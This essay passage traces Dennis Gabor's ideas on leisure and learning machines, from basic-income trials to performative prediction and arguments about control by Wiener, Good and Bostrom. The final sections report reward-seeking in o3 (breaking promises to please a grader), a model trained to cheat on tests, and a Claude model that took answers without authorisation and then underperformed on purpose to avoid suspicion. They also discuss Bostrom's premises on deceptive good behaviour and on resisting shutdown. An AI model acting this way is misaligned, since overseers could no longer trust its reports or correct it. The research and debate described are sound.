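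Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a daily structure, contact with others, an identity and a purpose. Whatley, in *The Future of Leisure*, objects that a wealthy heir can get all of these other benefits from charity events and golf. He also cites the psychologist David Fryer, who blames the distress of unemployed people on stigma. If Jahoda is right, people without jobs will need other institutions that make similar demands on them. Fryer's explanation implies instead that much of the harm should fade once being out of work is normal.

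Not all work does people good. In his 1972 lecture *Work in a Sane Society* (Schumacher Center for New Economics), Schumacher quoted a newspaper's remark that the assembly line "destroys initiative and rots brains", and noted that nobody had bothered to deny it. For some workers, idleness should be compared with work of this kind.

### What the cash trials found

Researchers have since given people money without asking them to work. Finland's social insurance agency, Kela, ran a trial in 2017–18. In 2024, OpenResearch, an American non-profit that Altman helped to fund, reported on a trial of a larger payment. In 2025, the German Institute for Economic Research (DIW) reported on a pilot it ran with the association Mein Grundeinkommen. All three trials compared recipients with similar people who did not get the full payment.

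| Trial | Recipients | Payment and length | Effect on work | Effect on well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25–58 | €560 a month for two years | About 6 more days of work in a year, 78 in all | Life satisfaction of 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 |
| OpenResearch | 1,000 people on low incomes aged 21–40 | $1,000 a month for three years | About 1.3 fewer hours a week; 2 percentage points fewer in the labour force | Less stress in the first year, but the gain faded |
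| Germany | 122 people aged 21–40 who lived alone | €1,200 a month for three years | No significant change, at about 40 hours a week | Higher life satisfaction and better mental health |

The Finnish payment mostly replaced unemployment benefit, so the trial tested whether people would work more if they could keep the money after finding a job. Finland also tightened its rules for unemployed people in 2018, which makes the six extra days hard to interpret, and fewer than a third of recipients answered the well-being survey. The American payment added to recipients' income, and they spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. Their lives did not collapse, but they did not become exceptionally creative either. The German group was small, and everyone in it already had a moderate income.

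These results count against the idea that an unconditional payment quickly makes people idle, but they are much weaker evidence about a lifetime of leisure. A 30-year-old who receives $1,000 a month for three years gets $36,000, while the same payment until the age of 65 would total $420,000. Someone who leaves a good job for a three-year payment must also find another when the money stops, so it is prudent to stay. Studies of lottery winners partly avoid this problem, because winners keep their money. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners reduced their annual earnings by only about 1 per cent of the prize.

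But lottery winners, like the people in the trials, live in a society where nearly everyone else works. Their friends are busy on weekdays, employers still want them, and their neighbours may think less of them if they stop working. If everyone had the same free time, people might build clubs, schools and customs around it, and the stigma that Fryer describes might disappear. People might also lose the habit of making an effort, as Gabor feared. A trial with a thousand recipients does not change these customs, and it leaves wages and prices almost unchanged. Most importantly, its recipients can still choose to work, while Gabor was asking about people whom nobody needs. Giving people money in a trial cannot reproduce that condition.

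### Meaning when machines do everything better

Danaher thinks there are good reasons to welcome the end of work. Most people work because they have to, and a job takes time they could spend on something they value more. Technological unemployment strengthens the case, since it becomes harder to insist that everyone do work that machines can do.

Danaher worries about the activities that would remain once work is gone. On a common philosophical view, a meaningful life requires people to care about what they do and to contribute to something of real value, such as knowledge, beauty or other people's welfare. Machines that replace workers will probably spread beyond factories and offices, and may also discover theorems, find cures and write music. People could still enjoy the results, but they would no longer have produced them. This threatens Gabor's remedy, which was for people to fill their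 leisure with knowledge and art. Danaher proposes an "integrative approach", in which people combine with technology to extend their own abilities rather than hand whole activities over to it.

One reply is that an activity can be worthwhile even if a machine does it better. The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people in a utopia without necessary work would play games, which he defined as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A climber who could take a helicopter to the summit still has a reason to climb. Chess players kept playing after computers began to beat the world champion, and most of them had never expected to be the best. Machines threaten friendship and the care of one's own children even less, because much of their value depends on who provides them.

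The reply is weaker for people who want their work to matter to someone else. If a machine would cure more patients, a doctor who kept treating them for the challenge would be putting their lives at risk for personal satisfaction. The doctor would need a different purpose, which a larger income would not provide.

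## Machines that learn, predict and gain power

While Gabor was warning that machines might gain power over people, he was building a machine that could learn. It was far too simple to be dangerous, but it shows what he meant by learning and how much more a machine would need to do what he feared.

### The machine that Gabor built

To engineers in the 1950s, a predictor was a device that estimated the next values of a signal from its recent ones. Norbert Wiener had worked on the theory during the Second World War, so that anti-aircraft guns could aim at where an aeroplane was about to be. An engineer can find the best predictor by solving a set of equations if the prediction is a weighted sum of recent values, but the work grows very quickly if the prediction also depends on squares and products of those values. Gabor (1954) proposed to avoid this work with a filter that would adjust itself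 during a training period, in effect designing itself. He thought it might even learn to recognise certain speech sounds.

Gabor, Wilby and Woodcock (1961), in *A universal non-linear filter, predictor and simulator*, described the finished machine, an analogue computer with 18 inputs, which could be the last 18 values of a signal. In about two thousandths of a second, it computed 94 terms made of powers and products of the inputs, multiplied each by an adjustable coefficient, and added the results. The 94 terms were only a selection, since a full polynomial in 18 inputs has 190 terms even if it stops at squares and products of two inputs.

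To train the machine, its operators repeatedly fed in a long record of the signal together with a target, the output they wanted. After each run, a training device changed one coefficient so that the mean-square error (the average squared difference between output and target) kept falling. The machine learned to predict when the target was a later value of the same signal, to remove noise when the target was a clean version of a noisy signal, and to imitate an unknown mechanism when the target was that mechanism's output.

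The device can adjust one coefficient while the other 93 stay fixed. Because the output is a weighted sum, a graph of the mean-square error against that coefficient is a parabola. Suppose the error is 5 when the coefficient is 0, 2 when it is 1, and 3 when it is 2. The parabola through these points is 2*x*² − 5*x* + 5, which has its minimum at *x* = 1.25, where the error is 1.875. The device sets the coefficient to 1.25 and moves on to the next. Each change may alter the best setting for the others, so the device has to go through the coefficients many times, but an error of this kind has no false minimum where it could get stuck.

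People chose the target, and the training device compared the machine's predictions with it. The machine had no goal of its own. It learned from a recording, which its predictions could not change.

### The warning of 1960

In his May 1960 *Encounter* article, Gabor warned, "Absolute power will corrupt not only men but machines." Reichardt (1967) quoted the line in *Computer art*, an article for Studio International.

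1. An electronic predictor makes forecasts that come true, and so builds up a reputation for accuracy.
2. Because it is a learning machine, it becomes aware that it is infallible.
3. It begins to use the power it has discovered.

The second step should add that accurate forecasts give a forecaster power only if other people believe them. The machine therefore has to learn that people act on what it tells them. Gabor's own machine could not have learned this, because none of its inputs carried information about its audience.

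Gabor did not think any machine could be infallible. In a passage of his 1963 book quoted in Javed's *Invent the Future* (2019), he wrote that rational thinking could not predict the future, even with the help of "any conceivable electronic computors", and could only map the probabilities as they stood at the time. But his warning does not depend on infallibility, because people will act on a machine's predictions if it has a good reputation.

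### How belief gives a forecast power

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton used a run on a sound bank to illustrate what he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. Depositors who expect the bank to fail withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it fail. Suppose a trusted machine forecasts that a bank will fail with probability *p*, and depositors' reactions to the forecast make the true probability 0.1 + 0.8*p*. Without a forecast, the bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing. A forecast of 10 per cent raises the chance to 18 per cent, so the forecast is too low. Only a forecast of 50 per cent is still correct after depositors react, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

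If the machine made that forecast about 100 such banks, about 50 would fail, and its record would look excellent. But about 40 of those 50 would have survived if it had made no forecast.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied this kind of feedback and distinguished a forecast that fits the conditions it creates from one that has the smallest possible error once its own effects are counted. In the bank example the two differ greatly, and which one the machine reaches depends on how it learns. The last column gives the expected squared error, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0.

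| How the machine learns | Forecast | Chance of failure after the forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From records made before anyone heard its forecasts | 10% | 18% | 0.154 |
| By retraining on new records until forecast and outcome agree | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| By trying out forecasts and keeping those with the smallest error | 0% or 100% | 10% or 90% | 0.10 |

The machine in the last row does best by making the future easier to predict. It scores equally well whether it announces that the bank is safe or that it is doomed. If depositors were slightly more trusting, so that the true probability was 0.1 + 0.85*p*, announcing certain failure would be the better choice, with an expected error of 0.05. That announcement would probably cause the bank to fail, even though the machine's only objective was accuracy.

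This gives Gabor's third step a mechanism, which Reichardt's summary lacks. It also suggests deposit insurance as a remedy, because it gives people less reason to run. Such insurance is a good example of what Gabor called a social invention. If insurance cut the 0.8 to 0.1, the forecast that matches its own consequences would fall from 50 to about 11 per cent.

TechRadar's *'The best way to predict the future is to invent it'* quotes Gabor's most famous remark, from his 1963 book: "The future cannot be predicted, but futures can be invented." A forecaster whom everyone believes can invent a future by announcing a prediction. Yet by 1972 Gabor wanted computer models to keep his mature society stable. Maddox objected in The Spectator that such models were no better than the assumptions they started from. They were not learning machines, so they could not have learned that their predictions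 could influence events. But a government that follows a model changes the events that would have tested it, and Gabor's own warning should have made him more cautious.

### Whether a machine can go beyond its maker

Many people in the 1960s thought such worries were unfounded because they believed a computer could produce only what its programmers had put in. Burck (1964) expressed this view in the *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, writing that a researcher could not make a machine do anything original without painstakingly telling it how.

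Gabor did not rely on this. In the same *Encounter* article he hoped machines would never replace the creative artist, but added that "in good conscience I cannot say that they never could." Reichardt, who quoted the line, thought computers lacked the imagination, intuition and emotion behind creative work. According to *The Soulless Usurper*, Taylor's history of early computer art, when a New York gallery showed computer-generated pictures in 1965, one newspaper called them "cold and soulless", and none sold. The US copyright office at first refused to register one of the artists' pictures because a machine had made it.

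In a talk published as ANU School of Cybernetics' *Once Upon a Time* (2024), Reichardt said that nobody had yet thought of machines as artists' competitors. Gabor had come close to that idea 64 years earlier, and Taylor attributes much of the hostility to computer art to fear of replacement. Image generators have since begun competing with many commercial illustrators for work, but whether a machine can be an artist is a harder question.

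Wiener attacked the same assumption in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), which *Science* published in the same month as Gabor's article. His example was a draughts program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. It scored each possible move by a weighted sum of factors such as pieces and mobility, then reviewed past games to find which weights correlated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the program could beat Samuel, who had chosen the factors but could not foresee its moves.

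### Wiener and Good on control

Wiener saw the danger as a machine doing exactly what people had told it to do. He compared learning machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could likewise bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. Wiener wrote that people should therefore be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

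Wiener doubted that people would notice a bad instruction in time to correct it, because machines act faster than their operators can understand them. In the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), he answered the objection that we can always turn a machine off by arguing that we can do so effectively only if we know that the danger point has come. Gabor's predictor makes that point harder to recognize, since the people deciding whether to turn it off may be relying on its predictions.

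In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Gabor's predictor gets more powerful as more people trust it, but Good's intelligence explosion would not depend on trust.

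### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined and extended these ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. The control problem is how to ensure that a machine more capable than its makers does what they intend. He argues from four main premises that this is hard.

1. Machines may become superintelligent, perhaps so quickly that one of them gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.
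2. Intelligence and goals are independent. A machine could be brilliant at pursuing almost any goal, including one that people would find pointless.
3. Very different goals make the same means useful. Whatever a machine wants, it will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps its goal and gets more resources.
4. A machine that understands its situation will behave well while it is weak, because people would otherwise change it or shut it down. Its good behaviour in tests is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong.

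Gabor had something like the fourth premise, since his predictor is useful until it gains power and dangerous afterwards, but his explanation is different.

| | Gabor's predictor | Bostrom's superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its power | People believe its forecasts | It can outthink people in almost any domain |
| Why it is harmless at first | It has not discovered its power | Harming people too early would defeat its goal |
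| Why it becomes harmful | Power corrupts it | It can now pursue the same goal without restraint |

Bostrom's machine needs no change of motive, whereas Gabor's presumably aimed only to make good forecasts until power gave it other ambitions. Gabor had neither the second premise nor the third to explain where those ambitions came from. By the definition used here, he anticipated Bostrom only in part. He saw that people might hand power to a machine because it had behaved well, but he gave a different reason for what happened next.

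Critics can fairly call that reason anthropomorphic. Gabor was adapting Lord Acton's remark about powerful men, who bring vanity and a taste for flattery to office, and a polynomial with 94 terms has neither. Part of the warning still holds in the bank example, because there the machine steers events only to reduce its error. But "corrupt" is the wrong word for this, since the machine starts steering as soon as it learns that steering works, and its aim never changes.

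Some critics say Bostrom makes a similar mistake. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that people want to survive and dominate because they evolved to, and that machines have no such history. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, replies that a robot sent to fetch coffee needs no survival instinct to work out that it can't do so if it is switched off.

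The reply is convincing for a machine that plans ahead and will act to protect the outcome it is pursuing, but much less so for a program that answers a question and stops. Who is right therefore depends partly on what goals training produces, which researchers can now study directly.

### What current systems have learned to want

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader has the same role as Gabor's training device. Unlike Gabor's machine, which had no representation of that device, a language model can have beliefs about its grader and act on them.

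A model that serves its developers and one that serves its grader behave alike when the developers and the grader want the same thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

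The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. An early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24 per cent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. The late version could behave honestly, but whether it did depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded.

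The same tendency grew over the run even when the choice was as trivial as single or double quotation marks in code, though more clearly in some tests than in others. The researchers also tested a version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests. The tendency was more than twice as strong in this version as in the unmodified model. *Physics of RL* offers a possible reason, based on a simplified mathematical model of training. The more varied the training tasks, the more likely training is to favor a habit of working out what earns reward, since that habit is useful in all of them.

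These results come from coding tasks and from versions of o3 without the safety training a public model receives. They also do not show why a model follows its grader. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding modification. Their measurement does not distinguish between the two, and only the second fits Bostrom's fourth premise.

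One cited case looks more like concealment. According to Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, the model obtained a task's correct answers without authorisation, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is some evidence for Bostrom's view that good behaviour in a test can mislead, even if the model had no larger plan.

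Wiener's warning fits the o3 results best. The grader's score was an imitation of what the developers wanted, and the model followed that score more closely with more training. Gabor was right that a learning machine can come to act on what it knows about the people and systems that judge it. But the change in o3 came from training, and the model held no power that could have corrupted it.

### Gabor's influence on Wiener

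Wiener certainly read Gabor, whose 1959 inaugural lecture he cites twice in the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, both times for its engineering. Wiener was developing a method by which one circuit could adjust itself until it behaved like another, and he credited Gabor with a similar method that had a different statistical basis. He was especially interested in Gabor's electronic multiplier, which both methods could use, and wrote that he was eagerly awaiting figures for its accuracy. In July 1961, Gabor, Wilby and Woodcock reported that it could perform more than 1,000 multiplications a second with an error of 0.5 per cent or less.

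Wiener cited the lecture again in *God and Golem, Inc* (Wiener), whose preface dates from August 1963. As before, he cited it for the multiplier, this time in a discussion of how machines might reproduce themselves.

In *Cybernetics*, one of these citations comes just a page after the passage on literal-minded machines, but Wiener did not connect that passage with Gabor. He had already used old stories about magic to make the same point in a 1950 book, nine years before Gabor's lecture. Gabor's documented influence on Wiener therefore concerns how to build learning machines rather than the reasons to fear them.

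There is no comparable evidence that Gabor influenced Good or Bostrom. Good was working in Britain in 1960 and could easily have seen *Encounter*, but that does not show that he read the article or was influenced by it. Bostrom quotes Good on the intelligence explosion, and his argument owes much more to that idea than to Gabor's warning about predictors.
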